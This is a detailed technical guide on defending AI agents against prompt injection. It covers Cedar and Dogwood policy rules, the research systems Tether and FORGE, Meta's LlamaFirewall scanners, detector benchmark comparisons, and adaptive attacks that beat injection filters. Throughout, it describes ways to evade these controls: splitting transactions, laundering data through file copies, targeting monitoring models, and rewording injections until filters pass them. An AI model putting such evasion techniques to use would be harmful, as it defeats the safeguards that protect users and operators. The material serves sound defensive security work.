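AgentCore's policies use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules. Each rule states who is permitted or forbidden to do what, on which gateway, and can add conditions on the token and the arguments.

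Suppose an online shop lets its refund clerks use an agent, but only for refunds below $500. A Cedar rule for this could be:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund_order",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-clerk" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The "principal" is the user identified by the token, the "action" is the tool, and "context.input" holds the arguments. The sign && means "and". If this is the shop's only rule, the engine decides three sample calls as follows:

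| Role in the token | Refund requested | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund clerk | $120 | Allow |
| Refund clerk | $750 | Deny, because the amount is too high |
| Sales assistant | $120 | Deny, because the role doesn't match |

Even if a customer's message led the model to treat the $750 as approved by a manager, the engine would still deny the call, because it never reads the message.

The shop might later forbid refunds to gift cards. A clerk's request to refund $120 to a gift card would then match both rules, and the engine would deny it. In Cedar, "forbid" rules override "permit" rules regardless of their order, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, just as OpenShell's deny rules override its allow rules. A security team can therefore forbid an action once, and no "permit" rule that a colleague adds later will allow it.

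### Checking rules drafted in plain language

A manager who knows the refund rules may not know Cedar, so AgentCore lets people describe a rule in English and uses a language model to translate it into Cedar.

The service then checks the draft against the descriptions of the gateway's tools, which catches references to tools or arguments that don't exist. Next, it turns the rule into a mathematical formula and looks for logical errors, using the same kind of reasoning as OpenShell's policy prover. Such errors include a rule that can never permit anything because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", or one that permits every order because it covers orders "of at least 100 or fewer than 100" items.

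When an administrator attaches rules to a gateway, AgentCore also checks how they combine. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund for gold customers. AgentCore rejects rules with such errors and returns a description of the problem.

The analysis can also show whether a change makes a policy more or less permissive. In an AWS example, a discount rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and someone narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive, even though the added condition looks stricter, because the rule now permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which it refused before.

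None of these checks can establish that a rule matches its author's intent. In *Understanding Cedar policies*, AWS states a requirement that refunds be limited to $500 or less, then presents a rule that permits only amounts below $500. The rule refuses a refund of exactly $500, but it contains no logical error that would cause the analysis to reject it.

That slip makes the rule too strict, which a clerk would soon notice. A rule that is too loose is easier to miss. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives "when the email contains @example.com" as a good example of a condition. If "contains" is translated literally, the rule would also accept an address at an outsider's domain that begins with "example.com". A company that wants to limit the purchasing agent to colleagues should require the address to end with the company's domain.

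### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each call separately, so an agent that can't refund $750 at once can make two $375 refunds that each satisfy the rule.

AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, in August 2026. A Dogwood rule can require that an earlier call took place, count calls, or add up their amounts. AgentCore already supports it, and existing Cedar rules work without changes. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that forbids transfers once the total within five minutes reaches $3,000. An agent that sends $1,000 at a time can make two transfers, but the rule blocks the third. A similar rule with a $500 limit could stop the shop's second refund of $375.

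The totals cover only one session, and the program that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier. A caller can reset the totals to zero by starting a new session, so AWS warns against relying on these limits to control a determined caller. The shop should have its own platform set the identifier, where the agent can't change it. Even then, a customer who opens a second conversation may get a new allowance. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can also look back over no more than 24 hours, so a monthly refund limit has to go in the payment system.

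Another AWS rule lets an agent transfer money only to an account it looked up earlier in the session. This prevents transfers to an account number the model made up. It gives less protection against injected instructions, because an attacker could include an instruction to look up their account first, if the lookup tool can find it.

### Tether: tracking sensitive data through copies

Even a record of calls may not show where data went. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read a sensitive inventory for local checks and to upload a harmless status report to GitHub. The agent uploads the report, overwrites it with the inventory, and runs the upload command again. The two upload commands are identical, so a policy that judges each command alone has to allow both or refuse both, although only the second upload leaks the inventory.

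A rule about earlier calls could forbid uploading a file after the agent has copied the inventory into it. But the agent might first copy the inventory to a temporary file, then copy it from that file into the report. Sistla and colleagues point out that such a rule can track only a fixed number of copies. The company could instead forbid all uploads once the agent has accessed the inventory, but this would also block harmless reports.

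Tether, a research system from Google and two universities, attaches a label to each file. In the example, the inventory is "Sensitive" and everything else is "Public". When the agent copies a file, the copy gets the original's label. The report therefore becomes Sensitive after the second command. A rule that permits uploads only of Public files then blocks the third command, and would do so however many copies the agent had made first.

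Tether also keeps a label for the text the model has received. If the agent displays a Sensitive file, this label becomes Sensitive, and so do the labels of files the agent later writes from what it has read. Copying a file without displaying it doesn't change the label, so the agent can move a Sensitive file and still upload an unrelated public one.

The example uses shell commands, which are harder to judge than calls to a refund tool. A refund tool does one thing, and its arguments give the order and the amount, whereas a shell tool's single argument is a command that can do almost anything. The text of a command such as "npm test" doesn't show what it will do, and running it to find out could leak the data before the policy engine has made a decision.

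Tether gets around this by running each command in a temporary layer on top of the file system, so changes don't affect the real files. It records the command's system calls and holds its network requests in a proxy. It then translates the recorded activity into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

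If a script reads one file and then writes another, system calls still don't show whether any text passed between them, so Tether assumes that some did. This avoids missed leaks but blocks some harmless work. For example, a search through the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two collections of software and system-administration tasks. Some of the runs included a hidden attack. They compared it with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews commands, both with its usual rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions:

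| | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts. It also allowed some requests to servers that weren't on the policy's list, even when it had the list.

The perfect score applies only to runs whose actions Tether can trace. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database queries, which the current version can block but not follow. They also found that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other would need a judgement about content. For instance, an agent that is allowed to edit a program could add harmful code to it without sending data anywhere it shouldn't. They refined the policy by running it on the benchmark's own recordings,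 so it might do worse on other tasks.

Tether's false positive rate of 4.7% is also a bigger problem than it seems, because attacks are rare. If ten runs in 10,000 were attacks, Tether could catch all ten and still block about 470 harmless runs. Most of its false positives came from edits to protected system files that the task hadn't called for. A company might prefer to ask the user about such edits rather than block them.

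Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove seven properties of their policy. One is that secret data never reaches an outside server, however many steps the agent takes. OpenShell's prover examines one request at a time and can't prove this. The proof assumes that Tether correctly worked out what each command did. An agent instructed to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version by exploiting gaps in the tracing. After two rounds of repairs, it succeeded in none.

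### FORGE: tracking what each action depended on

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, track messages and tool results instead of files. Their program, FORGE, records each event in an agent's work and links it to every earlier event that may have influenced it. Before a tool call runs, FORGE follows these links backwards and applies the policy to the events it finds.

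The policies use Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. One of them works roughly like this:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
- Deny any message to an outsider that is both tainted and carries a secret.

The first two rules refer to themselves, so they apply across any number of steps. In the purchasing department's case, the stranger's email is untrusted and the price agreement is sensitive. Once the model has read both, FORGE would block it from emailing either to the stranger.

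It would also refuse a proper reply to a genuine supplier, because FORGE can't determine which part of the text influenced the model and so treats every output as depending on everything the model had received. The department would have to handle its replies in a separate session that doesn't include both items.

Palumbo and colleagues ran four sets of tests. In the first, an agent had to summarise a document and email the summary, and some of the documents contained injected instructions. In the second, agents answered questions about drug safety and had to get approval before consulting a US government database. The third used τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The fourth used AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection in banking, travel, Slack and office work.

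| Test | Violations or successful attacks, without → with FORGE | Tasks completed, without → with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Document summaries | 5 of 5 → 0 of 5 attacks | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 |
| Drug safety | 40 → 0 unapproved accesses | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 |
| Airline service | No separate figure | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| Shop service | No separate figure | 86.3% → 87.4% |
| AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% of attacks | 83.7% → 62.5% |

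The zeros are expected, since FORGE is designed to block whatever its rules forbid. Prompts alone did badly by comparison. In the first test, the agent without FORGE sent a secret merger plan to the attacker every time, despite instructions not to leak data.

The effect on ordinary work was harder to predict. Enforcement helped in customer service, apparently because FORGE gives the agent a reason when it blocks a call, so an agent that tries to cancel a booking against the airline's rules can correct itself. The benefit depended on the model. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.2's score rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

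In AgentDojo, FORGE prevented nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks. Palumbo and colleagues also tried a stricter policy, which blocks any consequential call after the model has read untrusted text. Slightly fewer attacks succeeded (0.6%), but the agent completed only 33.2% of the harmless tasks. With a much simpler defence, which picks the permitted tools from the user's request at the start, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4% of the harmless tasks. That might be a better trade-off for many companies.

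All these AgentDojo figures come from tests of GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Injections succeed less often against newer models, so FORGE would help them less than the drop from 14.1% suggests. The tests also used a fixed attack that was not adapted to FORGE.

FORGE monitors only the calls that pass through the software it is connected to, so a program that opens its own network connection can bypass it. Unlike Tether, it also can't track data through an arbitrary shell command, so it suits agents with well-defined tools.

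### Agenra, AgentCap and ToolGuardian

Other researchers have designed languages for rules about where an argument came from and how often an agent may use a permission.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives the agent a short-lived pass for each approved call. In the paper's banking example, a pass to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must first have permission to check the balance. The payee can't come solely from untrusted text, so the agent can pay someone the user has named but not someone who appears only in a stranger's email. The purchasing department could apply the same check to email recipients, so a supplier's new address would fail until the employee confirmed it.

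No attack succeeded against AgentCap with GPT-5.4 in AgentDojo's 949 attack cases or in the 1,054 of InjecAgent, a similar test. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once, and the result depends on whether they correctly marked which sources to trust.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, study what happens when a company changes its rules. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the engine uses the first permission that fits. If someone extends the first permission to cover either file, an agent that deletes A first uses up that permission and can no longer delete B. The change only added rights, but it broke a legitimate task. It also lets the agent delete A twice.

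Agenra checks whether every sequence of calls that worked under the old rules still works under the new ones. In a test of 51 changes, it approved all 21 that kept existing tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the changes themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how often real changes go wrong. A change can also pass the check and still be unsafe. For example, raising the number of emails an agent may send from one to two keeps every old task working, but also lets the agent send a report twice.

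*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) deals with tools that are themselves malicious. It runs a new tool in a test environment, compares the tool's behaviour with its description, and applies logical rules to the results. It classified 14 of 16 tools correctly at its best setting, but it restricted all eight harmless ones. In a second test, it judged all 20 sample tasks correctly, but so did a language model and an ordinary Python program. Ravindran and Deochake note that they designed the tasks together with the rules.

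### Who writes the policy, and what happens when it is incomplete

All these systems enforce the policy they are given. Writing that policy takes knowledge that is usually spread across a company. For a refund tool, the refund manager knows which refunds are proper, the developer knows what each argument means, and the security team knows how an attacker might abuse the tool.

Writing policies can also take a long time. Sistla and colleagues say that security specialists needed about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. For their own 24-rule policy, they repeatedly had a language model write a draft, tested it on recorded runs, and checked it against the properties they wanted to prove. FORGE can also use a language model to translate written instructions into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may leave out a clause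 or add one that nobody asked for.

The effect of a missing rule depends on the policy's default. AgentCore denies any tool call that no rule permits, so if the shop forgets a rule for exchanges, the agent can't make them and somebody complains. Tether's test policy allows calls unless a rule forbids them, so a missing rule leaves a gap that may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

Denying by default doesn't help when a "permit" rule lacks a necessary condition. The shop's refund rule checks the clerk's role and the amount, but not whether the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. An injected instruction could make the agent refund another customer's order for $499. The engine would allow the refund, and the log would show an ordinary approval.

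Agenra's developers ran into this problem in their own example, in which an agent may send the public parts of a private report to a colleague named Alice. Agenra enforced each version of their policy exactly as written, but the first two had gaps. The first required only that the text be public and the address be Alice's, so the agent could send her any public text. The developers then added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields. An attacker could still have the agent run other text through that tool and send the result to Alice, which used up the one permitted release. A third rule required the tool's input to come from the report.

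As with a sandbox, a company can find some of these gaps by trying calls that ought to fail. AWS's sample code does this by testing a refund rule with a request for $750. The shop should also try a refund for another customer's order, a second refund for the same order, and a refund with an order date that doesn't match its records. Like OpenShell's audit mode, AgentCore's log-only mode lets the refund manager check a rule's decisions on a week of real requests before the rule starts blocking any.

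## Meta's LlamaFirewall: scanning text before the model acts on it

AgentCore's policy engine can block an email to a stranger, but it doesn't examine the message that led the agent to write it. Injection scanners check such messages before the model receives them. In April 2025, Meta released LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of scanners for agents that the company also uses in production. Independent researchers have since tested its main scanner on other kinds of text, and it performed much worse than in Meta's tests.

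### Three kinds of scanner

The simplest scanners, such as OpenClaw's, search for fixed patterns. The search takes almost no time or computing power, and anyone can read the rule to see why it flagged a text. But an attacker can avoid the listed phrases. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) wrote a pattern scanner to compare with trained ones. On their standard test data, everything it flagged was an attack, but it caught only 3.5% of the attacks. In a separate test, it flagged 337 of 1,472 harmless prompts, most of them about security, because people who discuss attacks use the same words as attackers.

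A small classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each text a score. It can detect an attack that uses new words if the attack resembles those in the training data. Classifiers are also fast and cheap. Groq, a company that runs models for others, charges $0.04 per million tokens for Meta's classifier, according to Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, so scanning a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost $40. However, the classifier usually receives only the text and not the user's task, so it can't determine whether a request to forward a file is part of that task.

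A second language model can take the task into account, but it is slower and more expensive, and its accuracy depends heavily on its prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave one model four differently worded prompts for detecting injections. The model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on the prompt. With the prompt that produced the 93% rate, it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection, which would make it unusable for screening a mailbox.

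| Scanner | Typical delay | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | Negligible | Almost none | Misses reworded attacks |
| Small classifier | 19 to 92 milliseconds per 512 tokens | A few cents per million tokens | Misses attacks unlike its training examples |
| Second language model | About a second per check | A call to a large model at each check | Accuracy varies with the model and its prompt |

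### What each part of LlamaFirewall checks

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* describes a program that runs different scanners at different stages of an agent's work. Each scan ends in a decision to allow the text, block it, or ask a person (Meta's *Prompt Guard Scanner Tutorial*). The three main scanners are PromptGuard 2, AlignmentCheck and CodeShield, to which developers can add their own fixed patterns.

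PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that checks user messages and tool results. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after the model processes a text. PromptGuard 2 is the only one of LlamaFirewall's main scanners that acts before the model processes the text.

AlignmentCheck uses a second language model to monitor what the agent does after reading. It receives the user's request, a record of the agent's steps and the action the agent has chosen, and checks whether that action serves the request. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked an agent to visit two websites and send feedback to their owners. The agent tried to open a third site that the user hadn't mentioned, and AlignmentCheck flagged the attempt after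 about 1.5 seconds.

In the purchasing department's case, AlignmentCheck would probably flag an email that sends the price agreement to a stranger, because the employee asked only for a summary. But its standard prompt instructs the model to accept any action related to the request and to give unclear cases the benefit of the doubt. If the employee had asked the agent to send the agreement to a supplier and an injected instruction had changed the address, AlignmentCheck might well have accepted the email.

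An attacker can also aim an injection at the checking model. To reduce this risk, Meta leaves tool results out of the text AlignmentCheck reads, but injected text can still reach AlignmentCheck if the agent repeats that text in its own reasoning. AlignmentCheck needs a capable model. In Meta's test of 600 scenarios, half of them with attacks, Llama 4 Maverick caught over 83% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless scenarios. Some much smaller models raised far more false alarms. Meta describes AlignmentCheck as experimental.

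CodeShield looks for security flaws in code the agent writes, whether or not an attacker caused them. For example, an agent may copy an unsafe database query from a popular web page. A first pass takes about 60 milliseconds and settles roughly 90% of cases, and a slower analysis handles the rest. In a test on hand-labelled code, 96% of CodeShield's warnings were correct, and it found 79% of the insecure code.

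### How PromptGuard 2 scores a document

Meta built PromptGuard 2 on Microsoft's DeBERTa, a family of small language models for analysing text. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 has 86 million parameters and handles several languages, while the faster one has 22 million and works best in English. Meta trained both on harmless web text and prompts, public collections of attacks, attacks it generated itself, and attacks from tests of the first PromptGuard. It also changed the training objective so the classifier would fit less closely to the harmless examples, which reduced false alarms on unfamiliar text.

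According to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, PromptGuard 2 labels a text malicious only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version also had a label for text that might lead a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped that label as too broad to be useful. A paragraph that asks the agent to send the price agreement to an outside address, without telling it to disregard earlier instructions, may therefore get a low score.

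Scores run from 0 to 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a text counts as an attack. In an example from Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, a harmless message scores 0 and passes, while one that tells the model to ignore its instructions scores 0.95 and is blocked. The security company F5 offers a PromptGuard scanner in its gateway for AI traffic, with a default threshold of 0.5. According to F5's *Prompt Guard*, a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

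The classifier can read only 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words. Meta recommends splitting longer documents into segments and scanning them in parallel. F5 overlaps the segments, which helps when an injected instruction falls across a boundary. In the supercomputing software DragonHPC, *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard* gives a document the highest score of any of its segments, so an attacker can't hide an instruction by surrounding it with pages of harmless text.

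This method raises the risk of false alarms for long documents, because one wrongly flagged segment is enough to flag the whole document. If the scanner wrongly flagged 0.1% of segments and its errors were independent, it would flag nearly 5% of harmless 50-segment contracts.

### The 2025 results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 security tests that combine these tasks with attacks. Palumbo and colleagues also used it to test FORGE. In the security tests, the attacker's text is inside data that a tool returns, such as a calendar entry. The benchmark then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

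Chennabasappa and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall's scanners on stored records rather than live agents. In these records, ten models had worked through the tasks, once without attacks and once with them. If a scanner flagged a successful attack, the researchers counted it as prevented. If it flagged a harmless run in which the agent had completed its task, they counted the task as failed.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
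|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it reduced the number of tasks the agents completed by about 1.5%. AlignmentCheck prevented far more attacks but reduced completed tasks by almost 10%. The two scanners tended to miss the same attacks. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that the combination let through 1.75% of attacks, compared with the roughly 1.2% expected if the scanners' misses had been independent.

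PromptGuard 2's results depend heavily on the threshold the operator chooses. When Meta set the threshold to allow a 3% loss of completed tasks, PromptGuard 2 prevented 81.2% of the attacks.

All the attacks used a single template, which presents the injected text as an important message to the model. Nobody had designed them to get past these scanners, so the results don't apply to an attacker who keeps rewriting a message until it passes. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that PromptGuard 2 alone may not be enough against more varied attacks. The scoring was also generous because it counted a flag anywhere in the record as prevention, and in live use some of those flags might come too late.

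### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

Because attacks are rare, Tether's false positives could far outnumber the attacks it stopped, and the same is true of a much more accurate scanner. Suppose a company scans a million documents, ten of which contain injections. Its scanner catches 99% of injections and has a false positive rate of only 0.1%:

| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an injection | 10 | 9.9 |
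| Harmless | 999,990 | About 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. This tends to surprise people because they look at the low error rate and forget how rare attacks are. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious commands, calls this mistake the base-rate fallacy and reports that its own models produced far more false positives than expected.

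Shire and Kim calculated how the proportion of attacks among scanned texts would affect the reliability of alarms from a classifier they had trained. If one text in ten were an attack, 89% of the alarms would be correct, compared with only 7% if one in a thousand were.

If the company blocks whatever the scanner flags, it stops nearly all the attacks but also withholds about 1,000 harmless documents. That could be worthwhile, because 99.9% of harmless documents still reach the agent. The harm depends on what happens to the withheld documents. The purchasing agent could notify the employee which email it had left out, and the employee could open it. An agent running unattended overnight might miss a delivery notice without anyone finding out.

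Logging lets every document through, including those that contain attacks. Someone also has to review the alarms. At five minutes per alarm, the security team would spend about 84 hours finding ten attacks, all of which the agent would already have read. A log is more useful for investigating an incident afterwards or estimating how much a scanner would block.

The company could also send flagged text to a slower, more thorough scanner. In this example, the second scanner would examine about 1,010 documents instead of a million. But the harmless documents among them are the ones that look most like attacks, so the second scanner may wrongly flag more of them than its general false positive rate suggests.

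*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies first-stage monitors that need little compute and examine a model's internal calculations. Monitors with standard training flagged 92–98% of harmless text formatted like an injection. Adding such text to the training data cut this to 3–16%, and the monitors still caught most of the attacks that had fooled the agent. These results come from applications included in the training data. In new applications, false alarms stayed low but detection was less reliable.

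### Independent tests of PromptGuard 2

In Meta's private test of direct attacks, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The first version caught 21.2%.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 detectors on the kind of text that agents read. This included text from AgentDojo, from τ-bench's simulated shop, where Liu put attacks into product names, and from BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers with injected instructions. For each test, Liu set every detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate, and also measured false positives at the default threshold.

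| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% |

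PromptGuard 2 did best on AgentDojo, the benchmark Meta had used. Liu points out that AgentDojo's attacks, unlike BIPIA's, are explicit commands to the model, much like direct injections. A scanner that looks for attempts to override instructions should therefore do well on AgentDojo and badly on BIPIA.

Other researchers also found that PromptGuard 2 misses many attacks. Fomin measured that it detected 37.3% of indirect injections, and Shire and Kim measured a detection rate of 36.9% for a mixture of six kinds of attack. *Prompt Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists a rate of 97.3% on one collection of attacks, so the measured rate depends heavily on which attacks are tested.

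*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a small trial with live agents on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The injected text reached the agent in four runs without a scanner, and the agent sent money to the attacker each time. The outcome was the same with PromptGuard 2 checking tool results. The trial shows that the scanner can fail completely on particular attacks, but not how often it does, because some runs repeated the same task.

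### False positives on ordinary business text

PromptGuard 2's low false positive rate has held up better than its detection rate. When Liu ran PromptGuard 2 on 7,504 passages from business emails, educational web pages and software documentation, it flagged about 0.1% of them. It flagged 0.4% of Fomin's harmless data.

Some rival scanners raise so many false alarms that they would make an agent almost unusable. At their default thresholds, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks and a scanner from ProtectAI would have stopped 69.1%, although none of the text contained an attack. PromptGuard 2 would have stopped 2.1%. PIGuard gave its highest score to a bank tool's message that a password had been updated. The ProtectAI scanner had flagged only 1.2% of Liu's business emails, so a company can't use a test on ordinary prose to predict how a scanner will treat the records and confirmations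 that tools return.

Text about security is harder for PromptGuard 2 to classify. It flagged 15.2% of the harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had chosen because they resembled attacks. Few purchasing departments receive such text, but an agent that summarises security reports or helps staff write prompts would process it every day.

Shire and Kim tried to solve this problem in their own classifier by adding 419 harmless look-alikes to its training data. False positives fell from 48% to 0.1% on examples they had written themselves, but stayed at 31% on prompts from public collections. A vendor that tests a scanner on examples like those in its training data could easily conclude that it had fixed the problem.

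A scanner that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise many in use. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless tool results, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, or 9,000 false alarms per million harmless documents. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would need to test the scanner on about 3,000 independent harmless documents and get no false alarms.

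### Newer scanners

Meta still offers PromptGuard 2 (*Llama Prompt Guard 2*) in its documentation, but the model no longer leads the independent comparison. Horizon-Labs caught more attacks in all three of Liu's tests and had almost no false alarms on tool results. Its developers trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found no AgentDojo, τ-bench or BIPIA attacks in the training data that could have given it an unfair advantage.

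PIGuard's excellent result on BIPIA is less encouraging because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. Those examples did not include the exact attacks in Liu's test, but the test attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. Fomin found a similar effect with a classifier that was 99.5% accurate on one collection of attacks when its training data included other examples from that collection, but only 79.4% accurate without them.

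Large language models have also become better detectors. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on web pages, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first in all three text formats. Even good detectors rejected many harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the leading models, about 4% to 5%, which would mean at least 37,000 false alarms in a million pages.

There is good reason to scan text separately even when the agent runs on a capable model. In the same study, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction during a task, the same model identified the page as an attack when it was asked only to look for one.

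Defenses have little room left to improve on AgentDojo itself. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a language model that cleans tool results caught 99.5% of attacks with no false positives. Its full title includes the question of whether the field needs stronger benchmarks, and Liu's results suggest that it does.

Meta's 2025 figures are therefore still a fair estimate of how well PromptGuard 2 handles explicit commands like those in AgentDojo, but not of how well it handles injections in general. The 17.6% starting point is out of date, like FORGE's AgentDojo figures, because the tested models included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

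Meta recommends that companies train PromptGuard 2 further on their own documents to improve it, but this can also make it flag more harmless text. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), further training helped the classifier catch attacks placed in Wikipedia articles but raised its false positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text from 0% to 47%. The rate on text from other sources stayed at or below 3%, so an average across all sources could have hidden this increase.

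A company should not relax other controls because a document gets a low score from any scanner. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines attacks that detectors rate as almost certainly harmless. If the purchasing agent were allowed to email outsiders whenever its incoming mail scored close to zero, a politely worded injection could get past the scanner and also give the agent that permission.

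## The 2025 adaptive-attack study: injection filters against attackers who adjust

Most of the scanner results in the previous section come from fixed collections of attacks that weren't written to beat a particular scanner. But an attacker whose email gets blocked can reword it and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including four injection filters, against attackers who could adjust in this way. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build agents.

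An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defence. Computer security has long judged defences against such attacks, on the principle that the attacker knows how the system works. The developers of *AgentDojo* considered a fixed set of attacks unsatisfactory and built their benchmark so that others could add adaptive ones, but most developers of defences kept using the fixed attacks that came with it. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, an earlier study by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, had bypassed all eight defences it covered, with success rates above 50%.

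### The twelve defences

| Approach | Defences | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark off outside text, repeat the user's request after it, or add a specially optimised prompt |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks |
| Filtering | Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Scan text with a separate detector |
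| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a test the attacker doesn't know about, to see whether the text changes the model's behaviour |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model. The other ten defenses are for prompt injection.

The defences outside the filtering group did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it, but Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate with adaptive attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching both let through more than 95% of adaptive attacks.

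### The attackers, their access and their budgets

The researchers used three kinds of automated attack as well as human testers, and chose whichever they expected to work best against each defence. For the filters, they used human testers and a search program in which a language model proposed an injection, received the results and revised it.

The program had up to 800 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. After each try it received the agent's response, the filter's decision and the filter's confidence score. Few outsiders would get that much information from a company's agent. The researchers allowed it because they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. They left it to others to study what resources an attacker would need.

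An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action, whether or not it finished the user's task. The researchers reviewed the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had exploited a flaw in the automatic scoring. The search program's attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one try worked, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per attempt, such as the 0.5% to 8.5% in the public competition described in the first section.

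### Results for the four filters

The table shows results for two of the four models that the researchers paired with the filters.

| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
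| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |

The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template, which the researchers ran themselves. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a filter, so testing that model with this attack alone would have made every filter look perfect.

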